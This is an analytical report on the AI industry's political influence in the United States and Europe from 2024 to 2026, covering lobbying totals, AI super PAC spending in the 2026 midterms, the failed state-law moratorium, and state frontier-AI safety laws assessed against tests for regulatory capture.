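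The government would need about $21 trillion of additional taxable profit to replace the whole 84 percent by taxing corporate profits at the current 21 percent rate. The entire US economy produces about $34 trillion a year. Corporate tax revenue fell in 2025, from $530 billion the year before, partly because a new law let companies deduct investment sooner, so building a data center may reduce a company's taxes for now.

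So the federal government isn't a rentier state and has a strong financial reason to keep people in work, but it doesn't depend on everyone equally. The top 1 percent of earners pay about 40 percent of federal income tax, so many customer-service jobs could disappear before federal revenue fell much. The shares are also only current figures, and they would start to support the rentier argument if the corporate share rose for years while the wage share fell. A small government can come much closer to being a rentier state long before a national one does, as Loudoun shows.

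### Who can afford to lose whom

AI companies also depend on governments. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might guarantee some of the borrowing that pays for AI chips and data centers. With a guarantee, taxpayers would repay the lenders if the company couldn't, so the lenders would charge less interest. OpenAI had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, far more than its revenue could cover.

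The reaction was hostile, and Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would replace it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. Yet in October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, which would also have moved part of the cost to taxpayers.

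Sacks's reasoning holds if one company fails, but not if a fall in demand ruins several at once. US officials insisted for years that they didn't guarantee the debts of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, then rescued both in 2008. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, believes markets are already locked into a future in which "all roads lead to big tech". The concentration of stock market value supports her worry, though the mild effects in Furman's simulation suggest the government could let the boom end without a catastrophe.

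During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the government dropped Claude even though Anthropic was one of the most valuable companies in the industry. Officials could do this because other companies sold something similar, the same reason Sacks had given.

This is evidence that a state can depend on one AI supplier without that supplier gaining control over it. It is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because the government wanted to use AI with fewer restrictions.

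### Why a stake isn't yet a political act

A 58-year-old woman with an index fund has a stake in light regulation of AI. To act on it, she would have to know what the fund holds, hear about a bill, believe it would lower share prices, and care more about that than about her son, who can't find a job in graphic design. Most people with a stake will fail to meet at least one of these conditions. The figures on investment, shares and jobs cover everyone who could join the coalition for financial reasons, so they give an upper limit on that part of its membership, not an estimate of how many have joined.

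Her stake can still matter if she does nothing, because it adds to the industry's structural power. In November 2025, President Trump gave the economy as a reason to limit regulation, writing that AI investment was helping to make the US economy the "hottest" in the world and that state regulation threatened it. The dispute over imported chips hardly matters for this purpose, because a politician can cite the 92 percent and few voters will ask whether it accounts for servers imported from Taiwan.

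The Trump administration has largely shielded AI equipment from its broad tariffs, according to Axios, although AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. The trade data can't establish why. Companies may have asked for the exemption and got it, or officials may have decided on their own that taxing chips no one made in the US would slow the build-out they wanted.

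## Spending records: AI money in lobbying and the 2026 US elections

US law makes lobbying reports public, along with the accounts of most committees that spend money on federal elections. If AI companies asked the government to spare their equipment from tariffs, for example, their lobbying reports may show some sign of it. These records are good evidence of how much the industry spends on politics, but they are poor evidence of what it gets in return. They are therefore more useful for assessing growth than victory, and hardly useful for assessing entrenchment or transfer.

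### What the records leave out

A company's quarterly lobbying report gives a total, a list of topics and the parts of government its lobbyists contacted. In spring 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The topics included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The report doesn't show what Anthropic asked for or how much it spent on each topic. Meta's totals also cover child safety and privacy, which it would presumably lobby about even if it had never built an AI model.

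Totals for AI lobbying are even rougher. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. But firms don't have to break down a client's payment by issue, so some of that money paid for other work. The figure also excludes spending on in-house lobbyists and on advice from firms that haven't registered to lobby for the client. For example, a large lobbying firm helps TurbineOne, a defense company, with its AI messaging, and neither has to disclose the fee.

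Election records have a different gap, because some nonprofits that spend on elections don't name their donors. Critics call this spending "dark money". Super PACs, which can't give money to candidates, must name their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and these nonprofits before the 2026 midterms.

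Even a super PAC's accounts can be hard to follow. Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Federal records also omit spending on state races, where Meta has concentrated its election money.

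### Federal lobbying by company

Most of the figures below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), both published by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight (2026) lists Issue One's figures for the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios.

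| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Amazon is among the largest spenders on lobbying. It spent $17.9 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and $4.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Totals vary depending on what each source includes. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports $13.1 million for Alphabet in 2025, a fifth less than Issue One's figure.

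Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that their combined spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 22 percent higher than in the second and nearly 60 percent higher than a year earlier. POGO's total for that quarter, about $7.5 million, seems to include more kinds of spending than Issue One's figures do, so combining the two in one table would exaggerate the rise. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta stayed ahead of the other big technology companies with $5.9 million.

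The established companies' spending is growing much more slowly. The 11 companies Issue One tracks and their trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's spending rose 344 percent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, but it started from $360,000.

All of this spending is small compared with the business it concerns. The eight technology companies in Issue One's 2025 count spent a combined $71 million on lobbying, or less than a dollar for every $10,000 that American companies now spend each year on data centers and their equipment. Tullock's puzzle about why campaign contributions are so small therefore applies to lobbying too.

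A company may also spend more on lobbying because it is in a dispute with the government or facing restrictions on its products, so rising spending does not necessarily show that it is powerful. Anthropic's lobbying grew while it was fighting the Pentagon over the use of Claude, and in June 2026 Commerce Department export controls on the company took its models offline for a time.

Nvidia is the case that most strongly suggests lobbying money changed policy, but it does not meet the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for capture, which requires evidence connecting the money to the decision. The company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to almost $5 million in 2025, and President Trump loosened the limits on selling its advanced chips to China twice that year. Issue One concludes that the industry's spending "paid off". But Nvidia's chief executive also met the president several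 times, and the president had his own views on trade with China, either of which may help explain the changes.

Opponents of the AI companies lobby too. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI developers to respect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Another music group, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. This spending fits Ball's prediction that industries with something to lose from AI would organize.

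### The crypto model

The AI industry's election spending follows a plan that the cryptocurrency industry tried first. Crypto companies fund the super PAC Fairshake, which raised a very large sum and spent it on candidates from both parties. It attacked a few prominent opponents and supported politicians who were friendly or might become so. When Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of crypto, lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts".

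Fairshake also spends smaller sums on candidates who are almost certain to win. This rewards friends of the industry and raises the super PAC's win rate, which it can then publicize. After the 2026 elections, a spokesman said that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

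### Two AI networks, and Meta

Leading the Future started in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has a stake in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. The industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China (The Next Web, 2026).

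Public First started a few months later to oppose it. It wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards, KERA News (2026) reports. Anthropic required that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that gets $20 million for public education can spend its other donations on elections. Public First Action doesn't disclose its other donors, but it told a reporter that they include employees of OpenAI and Google, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

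Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). KERA News put Leading the Future's total in June at more than $75 million. The two figures probably cover different sets of committees, but a legislator deciding whether to oppose the network would hear the larger one.

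Meta runs its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California (Issue One, 2025). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials who favor AI. By comparison, AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on the 68 House and Senate seats they contested in 2026. State races are cheaper than federal ones, and states have written most of the country's AI rules, so Meta may have chosen the better target. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that in California alone, technology companies and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on races that could decide the state's policy on AI and data centers.

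These sums are limited evidence that the coalition is growing. A $100 million budget can come from a few rich people, as much of Leading the Future's did, so it doesn't show that many hospitals, users or workers have joined. The lobbying records give a better hint of how broad the coalition is. One lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that there is no such thing as an AI client because every client now has AI in its business, though that would include clients who want protection from AI.

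### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Stan, whose figures are slightly higher, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

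Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it isn't clear that its spending caused it. Its side was outspent by nearly two to one, and voters had plenty of other reasons to choose Lasher. One critic in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that the network didn't celebrate publicly, and guessed that it knew it hadn't caused the result. Bores thought the attacks had mainly drawn attention to AI as an issue.

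The result also did little for the network's policy aims. Leading the Future had kept an especially knowledgeable opponent out of Congress, but Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the district would still send somebody who wanted stricter rules.

In other races, voters may not have known that AI companies were involved. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment, but not artificial intelligence. Gober won the nomination. An industry with an unpopular product has a reason to advertise about something else, and a victory won this way does not show what voters think of AI. It could still help the industry get policies that voters oppose if the new member votes its way.

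### The November results

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

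The network spent the most in a competitive race on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whom two of its super PACs supported with $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either AI network had backed in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which is generous given that the network had lost the most expensive AI race of the year and its own Republicans had also done badly. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future didn't respond when The Intercept asked about its spending. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that wants to limit corporate political spending, thinks that the companies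 underestimated how much people dislike data centers and fear for their jobs, and that they stayed out of close races for that reason.

Claypool may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the network had copied Fairshake in backing likely winners. A company that wants allies in Congress doesn't need to decide which party controls it. It can support candidates who would win anyway and hope they remember its support.

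### Why win rates don't measure influence

A network's win rate can be a poor measure of whether its ads work. Suppose one network's ads improve its candidate's margin by two points in every race. It backs ten candidates who would otherwise win by 15 points and ten who would otherwise lose by 5. Its win rate is 50 percent, and its money changes none of the results. A second network's ads have no effect, but it backs twenty favorites and they all win.

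Losses are just as hard to interpret. Super PACs tend to spend most when a candidate they care about is in trouble, so their most expensive races include many that were already going badly. The $64 million spent against Brown wasn't enough to beat him, but the result doesn't show whether the money reduced his support by half a point, five points or not at all.

Democrats also did unusually well in 2026. The country voted more than four points further toward them than public polls had suggested (Yglesias, 2026, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*). A Republican in a close race was therefore likely to lose whether or not an AI company had paid for her ads. Graham's loss might reflect anger about data centers, the national shift toward Democrats, or both.

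If a super PAC's candidates had an even chance in each of 18 races, they would win ten or more about 40 percent of the time. Fairshake's record in competitive races is therefore about what we would expect if its money had no effect, but it is also consistent with the money having helped a good deal in races where its candidates started behind.

Federal Election Commission spending totals can't show how the ads affected voters. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to know how similar voters behaved without the ads. One way is to compare voters in the same district who see different commercials because they live on opposite sides of a television market boundary.

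### Seats and fear

The networks might not need to win many elections. In a June interview with NPR, carried in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law. She thought a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates.

A state legislator who has heard that Bores faced $8 million of attack ads for writing an AI law may choose to work on a school lunch bill instead of an AI safety bill, even if she thinks there is only a 5 percent chance of the same happening to her. Unspent money can deter legislators in this way, and the $20 million that Leading the Future has left could do so in the next election.

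But the legislator also knows that Bores got $15 million of help and a lot of publicity. She may have heard of Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI money in his campaign and won his June contest for a state Senate seat. How much legislators fear a super PAC also depends on its reputation. White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' belief that its super PACs would beat them, and that November's losses weakened that leverage. The AI networks had a shorter record to begin with, and are unlikely to have gained from South Carolina.

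Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in the current session, and POGO cites a count that classes about half of them as attempts to reduce harm. So fear of the industry's money has not silenced every legislator. This is weak evidence, though, because introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills do not advance. A better test would compare legislators' actions before and after a well-known political attack, and check whether those facing difficult primaries became quieter than the others. It would also track what they removed from bills, since a legislator who fears the industry can keep her bill but delete the provision that would stop a product.

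### One coalition or two?

In Manhattan, the side that favored tighter rules spent almost twice as much as the other side. This contradicts an AI safety advocate's complaint, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The AI industry is divided, and its members paid for most of both campaigns.

One of the richest AI developers is helping to fund the opposition, which complicates any simple story of AI companies defeating everyone else. A fight between companies can also inform voters, because each side has a reason to publicize the other's donors.

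The two networks may be less divided than their spending suggests. Both accept some safeguards, and they agree about protecting children online. They mainly disagree about whether Washington should override state laws, and on what terms. On Stigler's view, a company that already meets strict standards can also gain if its rivals have to meet them. Spending records can't show whether a company is acting on that motive or on a sincere fear of AI, and Anthropic could easily have both.

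The coalition scenario requires AI companies only to defend deployment when someone threatens it. OpenAI's investors and Anthropic can oppose each other on a rule about publishing safety plans, which should make such rules easier to pass. But OpenAI and Anthropic would both stand to lose most of their business under a proposal to switch off the most capable models. Groups seeking such a shutdown would have to do without Anthropic's money, unless Anthropic was willing to fund a campaign to close itself down.

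## Policy records: who shaped the AI rules of 2024 to 2026

Legislators have so far fought mostly over smaller questions than a shutdown, such as whether AI developers must publish a safety plan. Bills, amendments and votes are better evidence of which side won than lobbying totals, because they record what each side got. They also provide some early evidence about entrenchment, but almost none about the transfer of control to AI, since people made all of these decisions.

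### Counting signs of influence

Researchers have started to study influence on AI policy across many cases at once. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, from bribery to complaining about unfair treatment. The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances, spread across 89 of the articles.

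That count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read, so it doesn't establish that capture is nearly everywhere. They took 25 from a collection of articles about capture that experts had gathered. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around international AI summits and negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles experts had gathered and 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Labeling the mechanisms of capture also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their differences, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

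One mechanism of capture is a government adopting the industry's framing. A minister who says that a rule could slow innovation might count as an example, even if she reached that view without talking to a company. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their list is most useful as a guide to what investigators should look for. Apart from public messaging, the category they found most often was companies ignoring existing laws or interpreting them to suit themselves. Companies that can do this don't need to defeat a bill, and a study of votes would not detect it.

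Another worry is information capture, in which companies give regulators so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. This is easier to check in the US because agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Businesses cited websites far more than research.

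This is some evidence against information capture through comments, but trade associations, which usually represent businesses, were among the groups that cited more. Companies may leave citations to their associations. A company that describes its own system may also have nobody else to cite, and regulators might value that description more than a list of journal articles. Many of the proposals haven't led to a regulation yet, so Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether the comments changed anything. They cite earlier research in other fields that found businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters do.

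The study excluded 10,452 of the 13,698 comments it collected because they were shorter than two pages. Most of these came from individuals. It also excluded near-copies from mass campaigns, including one by artists who objected to special copyright exceptions for AI companies. These exclusions were reasonable in a study of citations. Earlier research suggests that mass campaigns barely affect final rules, so the thousands of people who overcame Olson's collective action problem and wrote to their government probably achieved very little.

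Companies also reach officials through legislative hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

### What experts and politicians say

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked policy experts how AI companies influence policy. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 and approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider, in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Most did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence.

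The experts were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of rules that protect large companies from new competitors. This agrees with Ball, who points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such protection in recent decades. The interviews took place before any of the decisions traced below, so they aren't evidence of whether the experts' fears came true. That is also hard to establish, because the Carpenter-Moss test for capture starts with determining what the public interest requires, and the experts named 14 goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve.

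Companies may not need to persuade politicians who already want more AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 percent were to enable AI or invest in it, 22 percent to regulate or restrict it, 21 percent to train workers, and only 2 percent to compensate people who lose out.

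Politicians in governing parties talked more about opportunity and enablement than those in opposition, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year. Radical-right parties, which often attract voters whose jobs are at risk from automation, talked about AI much as conservatives did. Only the radical left mainly wanted restrictions.

This fits the idea of structural power, in which politicians fear losing investment and jobs. Victories would also be harder to reverse if opposition parties lost interest in regulation once they took office. But Chueri and Törnberg compared parties in and out of government and did not show that entering government changed anyone's mind. They also studied speeches rather than votes, and a politician who wants to subsidize AI may also vote to regulate it. Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1 percent of the total, which suggests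 that most parties haven't settled on a position yet.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress has often overridden state laws with a national standard, a step called preemption, but this bill included no such standard.

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws to a 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. In early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz asked the White House to override state AI laws. Google wanted a national framework in return, and OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" one. A lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium with no framework attached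 was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz. By this account, the bigger companies all wanted it but thought asking for so much might look greedy.

Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding to keep it in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A state that took any of this money and then regulated AI would have risked its share of a $42.5 billion broadband program. That share equaled 22 percent of Montana's annual state budget but only 0.3 percent of New York's. So the threat was weakest against rich states such as New York, which were also more likely to regulate AI.

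The moratorium's opponents had little in common. They included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and more than 140 civil society groups. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Teamsters union on workers, the Institute for Family Studies on pornographic deepfakes, and the National Conference of State Legislatures on the powers of state legislatures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument."

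Olson's theory helps explain why this counter-coalition was so strong. Unions, attorneys general and state legislators already had organizations, staff and access to Congress, and the moratorium gave them all a reason to act at once. Many state legislators who had no opinion on AI objected to losing the right to pass laws.

Supporters shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted child safety laws, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he was going to lose. Still, the industry lost its most ambitious request 40 days after the House approved it.

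The industry may also have lost allies because of the attempt. A consultant who advised opponents told Obsolete that national Democrats, some of whom had helped companies fight a California safety bill the year before, would now find it harder to oppose state AI laws.

### Preemption without Congress

Later that year, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. The order restored, without a vote, a milder version of the threat that the Senate had removed in July.

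Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules may already override parts of state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state laws. By the end of November no court had settled the question.

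Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress became milder. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and in exchange required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

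In July, Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. It would set national rules for transparency, audits and incident reports, and would bar states from adding to developers' duties in those areas but not in others. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan proposed letting any state law stand if it protects people more than the federal law. In 18 months, the leading proposal had changed from a ten-year ban on state rules to a national minimum that states could exceed.

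None of these proposals has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress's slowness has helped the states rather than the industry, which wants fewer rules, because state laws stand until Congress or a court overrides them. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that this could bring a federal standard without ending the differences between states.

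### The case for uniform or lighter rules

A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so it will often follow the strictest state's law everywhere. California's legislators could then decide which AI models Texans can use, even though Texans can't vote them out. This is a serious argument for anyone who wants the public to control AI, because most Americans might prefer a different rule from the one most Californians want, and only Congress can enact it for the whole country.

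The cost of complying with many different laws also falls hardest on small companies. Google can hire a lawyer for each state, but a company with six employees can't, so laws meant to restrain the largest developers could end up protecting them. Haste can make this worse, because legislators who know little about a new technology turn to the people who understand it, and Dickinson warns that these are often the dominant companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI says that a rule that takes years to write may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

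Rules can also do harm that nobody sees. If a strict testing requirement delays a good diagnostic tool by a year, some patients will get sicker than they needed to. They won't know the tool could have helped them, so they won't organize against the requirement. Olson's problem can therefore hide the victims of regulation as well as the victims of AI.

Supporters have found it harder to show that state laws conflict. Asked for examples in an Obsolete article, Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Complying with different definitions costs money, but Chilson didn't name two laws that a company couldn't obey at the same time. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, says that companies gave the same warning about a patchwork when California passed a privacy law in 2018, and that Congress still hadn't passed a national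 privacy law six years later. The newest state laws also exempt small developers.

The argument about who should decide is the best of these, but it supports a national standard, not the 2025 moratorium. Obernolte had made the same point that February, a few months before the House vote: "We can't preempt something with nothing." He then became one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House.

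### California, New York and Illinois

SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 California AI safety bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The Signal (2024) reports that technology companies lobbied on both sides, and that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against the bill. Polls generally found that Californians supported it, though the results depended on the wording. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it would stifle innovation.

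Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

Both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with strong support from both parties. That version would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law. They removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will apply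 from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a serious incident.

In July 2026 Illinois adopted one of the provisions that California had dropped, annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

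The three laws fit Peltzman's theory fairly well. New York, for example, kept the duties that cost companies little and dropped the ban that could have deprived a company of its main product.

Whether the industry won depends on the starting point. At the beginning of 2024, none of these three states had a safety law for frontier models. Now all of them do, against the wishes of several of the largest companies. But neither California's law nor New York's lets an official stop the release of a dangerous model.

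### Europe's delay

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The act's rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a shorter one that November, as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules. In 2026 lawmakers agreed to delay most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

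The companies that asked for the pause included the French AI developer Mistral, but also Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, which mainly use AI in other products. The AI-favoring coalition in Europe is therefore broader than the AI industry. The delay also mostly helps companies that use AI for sensitive decisions. Separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models had started to apply in August 2025, and the delay left them largely in place.

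Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically accepted the industry's call for simplification. They also cite a complaint that successive drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose AI grew weaker until its human rights protections were optional. But the Commission had a respectable reason for the delay. The technical standards that set out how companies can comply weren't ready, and the rules are hard to follow without them. Both accounts could be true, since the late standards gave the industry a good argument for a delay it already wanted.

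### Two tests for capture

The replacement of Colorado's AI law looks like regulatory capture. The original 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about things like jobs, housing and loans. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and so did the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to EPIC, the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements."

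The case meets most of the Carpenter-Moss test. In 2024 the legislature itself said what it thought the public interest required. Policy then moved away from that position and toward what the industry wanted, and at least one AI company took strong action to bring about the change.

It is much less clear that xAI caused the change. Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024 and asked legislators to revise it. The federal government was also suing and had threatened to withhold broadband money. The act also applied to employers and lenders that used AI, so they had their own reasons to want it weakened. Without drafts or letters that tie the deletions to xAI's requests, Colorado is a plausible but unproven case of corrosive capture.

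California's SB 53 does not look like capture, although companies much preferred it to SB 1047 and Anthropic endorsed it. It gave developers new duties, so policy moved toward the public interest as Wiener and other supporters of regulation described it. The baseline here is existing law, because SB 1047 was vetoed and never became policy. Compared with that bill, SB 53 could be called a retreat. The law's main provisions also follow recommendations that Newsom's expert group had published for anyone to criticize. The group wasn't entirely independent of the industry, since one of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and runs an AI company. But it recommended more regulation than California had, which makes capture less likely.

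### Which wins lasted

| Industry win | Date | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | September 2024 | California passed a narrower law after 12 months |
| House vote for the moratorium | May 2025 | The Senate removed it after 40 days |
| Executive order against state laws | December 2025 | Still in force; courts haven't settled its reach |
| Weaker RAISE Act | December 2025 | Stands; takes effect in January 2027 |
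| Weaker Colorado law | May 2026 | Stands |
| Delay of EU high-risk rules | 2026 | Stands; ends in December 2027 for most of them |

Opponents fully reversed one of these wins and partly reversed another, both within a year. Those two wins are the oldest. The others are all less than a year old, and opponents may not have had time to undo them. The industry may lose when it asks for something sweeping in public and win when it quietly narrows a bill, but the newer wins are too recent to confirm this.

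The table also leaves out bills that legislators never wrote because they expected to lose, and it doesn't show that the industry defeated a majority each time. Most voters have never heard of the RAISE Act, and those who want AI regulated may not care whether the law includes a particular ban. So these cases only partly support the victory link. Companies often weakened rules that the public broadly favored, but they couldn't prevent rules altogether.

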